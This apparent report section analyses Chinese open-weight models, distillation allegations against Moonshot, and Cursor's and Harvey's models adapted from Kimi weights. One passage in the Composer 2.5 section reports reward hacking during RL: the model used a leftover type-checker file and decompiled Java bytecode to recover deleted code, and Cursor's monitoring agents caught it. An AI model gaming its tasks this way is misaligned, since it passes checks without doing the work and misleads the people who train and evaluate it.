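Anthropic challenged the idea that China is the source more directly on 23 February 2026, four weeks after the release of K2.5. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. Together, the three companies had allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges.

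| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, avoiding censored topics |

Anthropic said Moonshot had used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the campaign harder to recognize. It linked the accounts to Moonshot through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot employees. Anthropic alleged that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's hidden reasoning.

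If the matching is correct, it is good evidence that Moonshot's staff used Claude heavily despite Anthropic's ban on access from China. It is weaker evidence of what they did with the answers, because a company also sends many repetitive requests when it compares a competitor's model with its own. Anthropic said the requests looked different from normal use, but published only one approximate example and none of the underlying records. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and has long supported export controls, which it argued for in the same post.

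Anthropic accused the companies of breaking its terms of service and regional restrictions, a narrower charge than the alleged violation of "corporate law" that Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic also described distillation as a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models.

The dispute became diplomatic after Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). He did not include that information in the post. According to Chan and O'Brien, the administration called the methods "covert" but not necessarily illegal, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of more sanctions.

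*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with a short introduction by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, records the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about Moonshot's K3. The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. Both statements can be true if Chinese companies distil only their own or each other's models. Moonshot's technical report on K2.5 describes distilling earlier Kimi models and does not name Claude as a source of training data. But neither the denial nor the report addresses Anthropic's specific evidence about accounts and employees.

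If the charge is true, some of Kimi's ability came from Claude, and some of that could have passed into Composer 2. Anthropic did not date Moonshot's campaign or name the model that benefited, so it is unclear whether K2.5 was involved. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion, less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 30 trillion tokens in K2.5's pretraining. However, a small amount of good data can have a large effect late in training, and Moonshot's alleged targets included coding and tool use, the abilities Cursor needed most.

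Anthropic went further and claimed that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Its own figures give this claim mixed support. DeepSeek, the most-used Chinese developer on OpenRouter, had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude of the developers Anthropic accused, and Anthropic did not accuse Alibaba, whose Qwen models account for most downloads of Chinese models. Distillation also cannot explain DeepSeek's attention method or its software for mixture-of-experts models, because Claude's answers do not contain those designs. Measuring how much ability Claude's answers added would require comparing models trained with and without them.

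If true, the charge would weaken the claim that Chinese laboratories are the original source of their models' abilities. A laboratory that needs a rival's answers to catch up cannot easily use the same method to get ahead. But the charge would not change who supplies the weights, since Cursor could download and retrain K2.5 but not Claude, wherever K2.5's abilities came from.

### The strongest version of the claim

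Without Chinese open-weight models, companies adapting an open model would have had to start from a weaker one. Researchers would have lacked their most popular test models and some useful methods. Closed American models would probably have improved at a similar pace, although their developers would have faced less price competition.

Qwen accounts for the lead in downloads and DeepSeek for much of the lead in tokens, while Kimi, the model family that includes K2.5, is prominent mainly in coding products and a few specialized ones. Composer 2 is evidence that Chinese open weights matter in products, but the evidence that they "drive" global AI in other senses comes from other companies' work.

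The evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies have driven open-weight AI since the second half of 2025. They supply most of the weights that developers download and publicly adapt, and Western engineers have adopted several of their methods. This claim is stronger than Lv's "influence" but much narrower than Tian's, which covers AI as a whole. American companies still have the most capable models overall and most of the business customers in the United States.

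## Whether adaptation is replacing training from scratch

Composer 2 fell short of the frontier, but its successor, built on the same Chinese weights, came much closer. However, when Cursor announced that successor, it also said it was training a much larger model from scratch.

### Composer 2.5

Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, two months after Composer 2, and this time named the base model immediately. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, both models started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor again continued the pretraining and then used RL, but with more compute, harder tasks and a new kind of feedback.

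The new feedback addresses a weakness of ordinary RL, which gives a single reward for a session of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Suppose the model makes 300 tool calls, one of them to a tool that does not exist. It gets an error message but still solves the task. If the session scores above its group's average, the algorithm makes everything in it more likely, including the mistaken call.

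At the point of the mistake, Cursor inserts a short hint, such as a list of the available tools. The model calculates the probabilities of its next tokens with and without the hint. The hint might reduce the probability of choosing the missing tool from 30 percent to 2 percent. Training then moves the probabilities without the hint towards those with it, for that turn only.

A common measure of the gap is the sum of p ln(p/q) over the possible choices, where p is the probability with the hint and q is the probability without it. The sum is about 0.28 in this example and falls to zero when p and q are equal for every choice. The method is distillation with the model as its own teacher, so Cursor didn't need another company's outputs for it.

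Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. During RL, the model had begun to solve most of its training tasks, and the algorithm learns nothing from a task when every attempt earns the same reward. In one method for making new tasks, an agent deletes a feature from a working program. The model must write the feature again, and the program's tests check the result.

Such tasks are easy to produce in large numbers, but deleting code can leave traces of the answer. In one case, the model used a leftover file from a Python type checker to work out the deleted function's inputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both cases with monitoring agents.

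The table gives percentage scores from *Composer*, Cursor's product page for the model. The rival models' scores on the two public tests come from their developers, and their CursorBench scores are at the highest effort level shown.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7 | 69.3 | 69.4 | 82.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7 | 79.8 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
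| CursorBench 3.1 | 52.2 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 64.3 |

Composer 2.5 was about level with Opus 4.7 on all three tests but far behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. At their default effort settings, Opus 4.7 (61.6 percent) and GPT-5.5 (59.2 percent) both scored lower than Composer 2.5 on CursorBench.

*Model Drop*, in the newsletter Handy AI, objected that Cursor relied on its own benchmark, published no system card (a report on a model's tests and risks) and offered the model only in its own products. Artificial Analysis's independent Coding Agent Index answers the first objection. Composer 2.5 scored 62 on it, 14 points more than Composer 2, and came third behind Opus 4.7 (66) and GPT-5.5 (65). An average task cost $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5, $4.10 with Opus and $4.82 with GPT-5.5.

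This is the best evidence so far that adaptation can bring a company close to the frontier in one field. It is also cleaner evidence than Composer 2 provided. The base stayed the same, so the 14 points must come from what Cursor did after March, not from a better Chinese model.

### What the further training cost

Cursor says its own training accounts for 85 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5, up from about 75 percent for Composer 2. The chart on the product page divides the total into Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor's training, so the base here includes K2's pretraining. If that base took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as estimated earlier, Cursor's training would have taken about 5.7 times as much, or 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

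At the rate assumed earlier for Composer 2, 20,000 H100 chips would need 39 days for this. SiliconANGLE reported in April that SpaceX planned to give Cursor tens of thousands of GPUs to train Composer 2.5. Few companies could easily afford training on this scale, and the word "adaptation" understates it.

If a company's own training takes r times the compute used to train the base, starting from free weights saves 1/(1 + r) of the total compute. The saving fell from a quarter for Composer 2 to 15 percent for Composer 2.5. For the later model, Cursor could have trained a base like K2.5 with only 18 percent more compute than it used, if it had known how.

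### Harvey's Tenet

The second premise was that other companies can do the same. The best-documented case is Harvey, which sells software to law firms. For years it had sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August 2026 it announced its own model, Tenet, which is built on Chinese weights. OpenAI is also an investor in Harvey, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*.

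Harvey describes about 1,750 training tasks. Each includes a set of client documents, a list of yes-or-no criteria (50 on average) and a request of around 50 words, like one a partner might send a junior lawyer. The model reads the client documents and writes the requested work, which another model, Kimi K2.6, grades. The reward combines the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion.

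Harvey made eight attempts at each task and compared them with one another, as Cursor does. Unlike Cursor, it adjusted the rewards for their spread, which can turn tiny differences into strong signals. To counter this, Harvey had the grader judge nearly tied groups again.

The largest difference from Composer 2 is that Harvey left Kimi K3's original weights unchanged. It used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small correction to each table of weights. The correction is the product of two narrow tables, and training adjusts only those. A 4,096 by 4,096 table has 16.8 million weights. With a width of 64, as in Tenet, the two narrow tables together have 64 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 524,000 weights, 3 percent as many.

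Harvey used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months to train Tenet, or roughly 220,000 chip-hours. K3 had been public for at most six and a half weeks by the end of August, so the two months may include early access or work on another model. At an assumed rent of $5 per chip-hour, the chips would cost about $1.1 million, not counting salaries or the legal experts who wrote and checked tasks. By the estimate above, Composer 2.5 took about 18 million H100-hours. Even if one B300 does the work of four H100s, Tenet took about a twentieth as much computing.

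### How good Tenet is

Harvey's main test is its own Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB), where a task counts as complete only if the work meets every criterion. According to Plushcap's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work*, a summary of a Fireworks AI post, Tenet completed 19.7 percent of the tasks and the original K3 completed 10.8 percent.

This strict rule partly explains both the low scores and the near-doubling. If a task had 50 independent criteria, a model with a 95.7 percent chance of meeting each one would complete about 11 percent of tasks. At 96.8 percent, it would complete nearly 20 percent. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how a small improvement on each criterion can almost double the number of completed tasks. The increase could still matter to a law firm, because a partner has to find and correct whatever the model missed.

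Tenet ranked second on LAB, and Harvey reports that it ranked first on a related test of contract work. The first-place result is weak evidence because Tenet beat K3 by 2 percentage points, a single task out of 50, and Harvey ran all the models itself.

Tests designed by other organizations are more useful, though not all of them compared the models under the same conditions. On Mercor's APEX Agents, Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness but compared it with scores that Mercor had published for the other models. The harness alone raised K3's score from 58.8 to 67.5 percent. It also raised Claude Fable 5's score by 7.7 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 4.2, so part of Tenet's apparent lead over some models comes from the harness. On Redline Bench, a contract negotiation test made by the legal company Crosby, Harvey used the standard setup, and Tenet still did much better than K3.

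Training did little to improve Tenet's legal reasoning. On the hard part of Scale AI's professional reasoning test, Tenet scored 36.8 percent and K3 scored 36.0 percent, a difference Harvey calls statistically insignificant. Training seems to have made Tenet more thorough at legal work without teaching it more law.

Harvey's experiments with other Chinese models separate the effects more clearly. In one, a model had to search up to 80 million tokens of company documents for risks before a merger. No existing system met more than 43.8 percent of the criteria. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 met 46.1 percent in a new harness that let it hand documents to sub-agents, and 60.1 percent after training on its own best attempts. The training added about 14 points, mostly by teaching the model to delegate more of the reading.

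In another experiment, Harvey trained GLM-5.2 to extract facts from large sets of documents. The trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answers and 12.1 points on citations, at about a tenth of the cost.

Harvey's results support the second premise better than anything Cursor did, because many companies can afford 150 chips. But Harvey had outside help. Fireworks AI provided the training platform for Tenet, Applied Compute and Baseten worked on the GLM models, and Mercor supplied experts. A smaller company can pay for much of this help, but it still needs people who can say what good work in its field looks like.

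### The model trained from scratch

Cursor, by contrast, moved toward training from scratch. When it announced its partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". In May, it said it was training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

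If the comparison is with Composer 2.5, the figure is about 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same assumed rate, this would take 15 months on 20,000 H100s or three months on 100,000. Cursor could hardly have done this with the tens of thousands of chips it had before.

Michael Truell presented the model at Cursor's first conference on 16 June. According to *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Machine Heart, he said it had more than 1.5 trillion parameters, 1.5 times as many as K2.5, and that Cursor had used over 100,000 GPUs to pretrain it. Truell said Cursor still liked open models, but that training from scratch gave it more control over the model's behaviour and let it fit the model to the work developers care about. The model would also be general rather than limited to code.

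On 8 July, the two companies released Grok 4.5, which is very probably the model that Truell had described. *SpaceX与Cursor最快本周三发布联合AI模型*, a Wallstreetcn report by 鲍 (Bao) from the day before, linked Grok 4.5 to that model, citing The Information. But neither company's launch announcement mentions training from scratch or the number of parameters. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) mentions tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300s rather than more than 100,000 GPUs. After 30 November, Cursor's page for Composer still described the larger model as in training, though that text dates from May and may be out of date.

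SpaceXAI published these scores, in percent. DataCurve, an outside company, ran the second test with the same harness for every model.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Claude Fable | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0, developers' own harnesses | 62.0 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 55.8 | no score |
| DeepSWE 1.1, common harness | 53 | 70 | 67 | 59 | 44 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 83.4 | 78.9 | no score |
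| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.7 | 80.4 | 58.6 | 69.2 | 62.1 |

Elon Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is fair on some tests, but on DeepSWE, Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 only when each model used its own developer's harness. GLM-5.2, whose weights are free, came within 2.6 points of Grok 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Training from scratch with ten times the compute therefore brought Cursor and SpaceXAI near the frontier, but Claude Fable was still ahead on every test.

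It is hard to tell how much better Grok 4.5 is than Composer 2.5. The two companies used different versions of Terminal-Bench, and Cursor left Grok 4.5 out of its CursorBench comparison because of the leaked codebase. Even if Grok 4.5 were clearly better, that would not show that K2.5 had limited Cursor. Grok 4.5 also had more compute, a broader mix of data and SpaceXAI's engineers, any of which could explain an improvement.

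### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX secured an option to buy Cursor in April and exercised it two trading days after going public in June, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). It paid $60 billion in shares, about 23 times Cursor's reported annualized revenue of $2.6 billion. Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* attributes the deal to each company having what the other lacked. Cursor had a popular product but had to compete with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, while SpaceX had more than 700,000 GPUs.

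Cursor gave a similar reason when the sale closed on 14 August, writing that access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs would let it build stronger models that cost less to run (Cursor, 2026). It presented Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result.

On 30 November, SpaceX dropped the Cursor name and made the editor the desktop app of Grok Build, its own coding product. *Cursor wird Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that other companies' models should continue to work in it as before. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that developers had liked Cursor partly because it was neutral between models. SpaceX's ownership makes that neutrality harder to maintain. OpenAI had planned to end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November, but then extended that access without giving an end date, according to *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok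 Build* (AlternativeTo, 2026).

### A stage or a lasting alternative

In March, Atlasis said the real race was to build the best product on someone else's model. Within months, Cursor, the company that prompted the remark, was training its own. That counts against the claim that adaptation is replacing training from scratch, but it fits the weaker idea that companies adapt other companies' models until they can afford to train their own. Federico Cassano had also seen it that way.

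Cursor had to sell itself to get enough chips to train a model from scratch. It had been short of chips even with billions in revenue, and few companies that adapt models will find a buyer with hundreds of thousands of them. Harvey does not seem to be moving toward training from scratch. It started with a fine-tuned model, gave that up for general models from the large labs, and then returned to training with open weights. Its published plans include more compute and new generalist models, but no pretraining.

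Cursor has not formally abandoned the smaller model either. In *Introducing Grok 4.5*, it promised to keep offering Composer 2.5 and to release new models of its size, but did not say whether they would start from Chinese weights. Another issue of Handy AI's newsletter, *Model Drop* on Grok 4.5, judged that the Composer line appeared to be dead. Composer 2.5 was still the newest model on the Composer page after the renaming, more than six months after its release, so the promise of new models remains unfulfilled.

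Adaptation also cannot replace training from scratch entirely. If companies all stopped pretraining, they would soon be competing to improve the same ageing weights. But any number of companies can adapt the same base. A hundred companies could adapt K3 for every one that trains a rival to it. Adaptation would then be the normal way to make a model, though further progress in general ability would still depend on the few companies that pretrain.

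The two approaches also have more in common than the argument suggests, since they differ mainly in who does the pretraining. Grok 4.5 went through RL on hundreds of thousands of tasks, many of them in software engineering. Cursor's earlier model helped build the training environments, so what Cursor learned from adapting K2.5 was also useful for training from scratch.

### Leads that do not last

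A company that adapts a model for one field risks losing its lead when the next general model comes out. According to Sacra's *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, four general models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, Grok 3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7) overtook Harvey's earlier fine-tuned model on a legal benchmark, and Harvey scrapped that model.

A general model may have overtaken a specialized one again in the summer of 2026. On 22 June, Morano (2026) reported on a blockchain news site that Harvey's adapted version of GLM-5.1 met 91.3 percent of LAB's criteria, up from 85.3 percent for the original and more than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. On 8 July, SpaceXAI announced that Grok 4.5, a general model, ranked first on LAB. It is not certain that Grok 4.5 was better than Harvey's model, because SpaceXAI may have used the stricter measure of completed tasks or a ranking that left out Harvey's model.

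Composer 2.5 did not keep its position for long either. The blogger goncalovelosa drafted an article about its third place in late May and had to revise it two weeks later, after the release of Opus 4.8, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last at a much lower price. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* now uses different tests, so the score of 62 is not comparable with current ones.

New general models can displace adapted ones, but some have open weights and can also serve as the next base. Harvey went from GLM-5.1 in June to Kimi K3 in August and could reuse its experience in designing tasks and criteria. A company that spends a million dollars on training can afford to start again several times a year, but starting again costs Cursor far more. A company that adapts a model heavily therefore pays much of the cost of training from scratch and still depends on someone else's releases.

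### Price, control and private data

An adapted model can be worth making even if it isn't the best, and the most convincing reason is price. A job that reads a million tokens and writes a hundred thousand costs 75 cents with standard Composer 2.5 and $2.60 with Grok 4.5. Cursor now has a more capable coding model but still describes Composer as its most price-efficient. Harvey rewarded Tenet for using fewer tokens and reports that it improved the quality of the work while keeping the cost stable.

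Companies also gain control. OpenAI can withdraw access to its models, as its plans for Cursor showed, but nobody can switch off weights that a company has downloaded. But adaptation gives less control than training from scratch. Cursor could not choose what K2.5 had learned in pretraining, and the model's Chinese origin brought Cursor into conflict with Congress. Truell cited control as a reason to train the whole model.

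Private usage data is as useful for training a model from scratch as for adapting an existing one. Cursor's users' reactions helped train Composer, which partly supports the idea that such data is an advantage large labs cannot copy. But Grok 4.5's training also included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers and agents work with code.

Harvey is a poor example of this advantage, although Wu Xiaoling presented it as one. Harvey says it used no customer data to train its models, relying instead on public legal material, synthetic tasks and experts it reached through Mercor and others. Anthropic or OpenAI could hire similar experts, so Harvey's lead rests on choosing the right tasks and getting the details right, which is harder to defend than exclusive data.

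### Where companies compete and earn

None of the adapted models described here has led a broad ranking of ability. Composer 2.5 came within four points of the top score in coding, and Tenet came first or second in legal tests that Harvey designed. The most capable general models still come from developers that pretrain their own, including the Chinese developers.

The commentators have a better case if they mean where companies compete for customers. Harvey's history is the clearest evidence. Its annual recurring revenue rose from $50 million at the end of 2024 to $150 million in November 2025, according to Sacra's *Implementation beats model training in legal AI*. Harvey had already dropped its custom model, and Sacra attributes the growth to fitting other companies' models into Word, document systems and lawyers' routines. Customers were evidently paying for the product rather than a custom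 model. Harvey took up adaptation again only afterwards, so this growth is not evidence for adaptation either.

SpaceX's purchase of Cursor also shows how much a product can be worth. SpaceX already had chips and a general model, but it still paid $60 billion for a company whose own best model was built on free Chinese weights. It is unclear from the price how much of that value came from Composer, because Cursor also sold access to Claude, GPT and other models.

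Even with a good product, Cursor still had to compete on models. It responded to Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools first with a cheap adapted model and then with one trained from scratch. This is compatible with TMTPost's claim that a better model no longer secures a business. But that claim does not imply that a company can neglect its model, since the rivals that hurt Cursor most trained their own.
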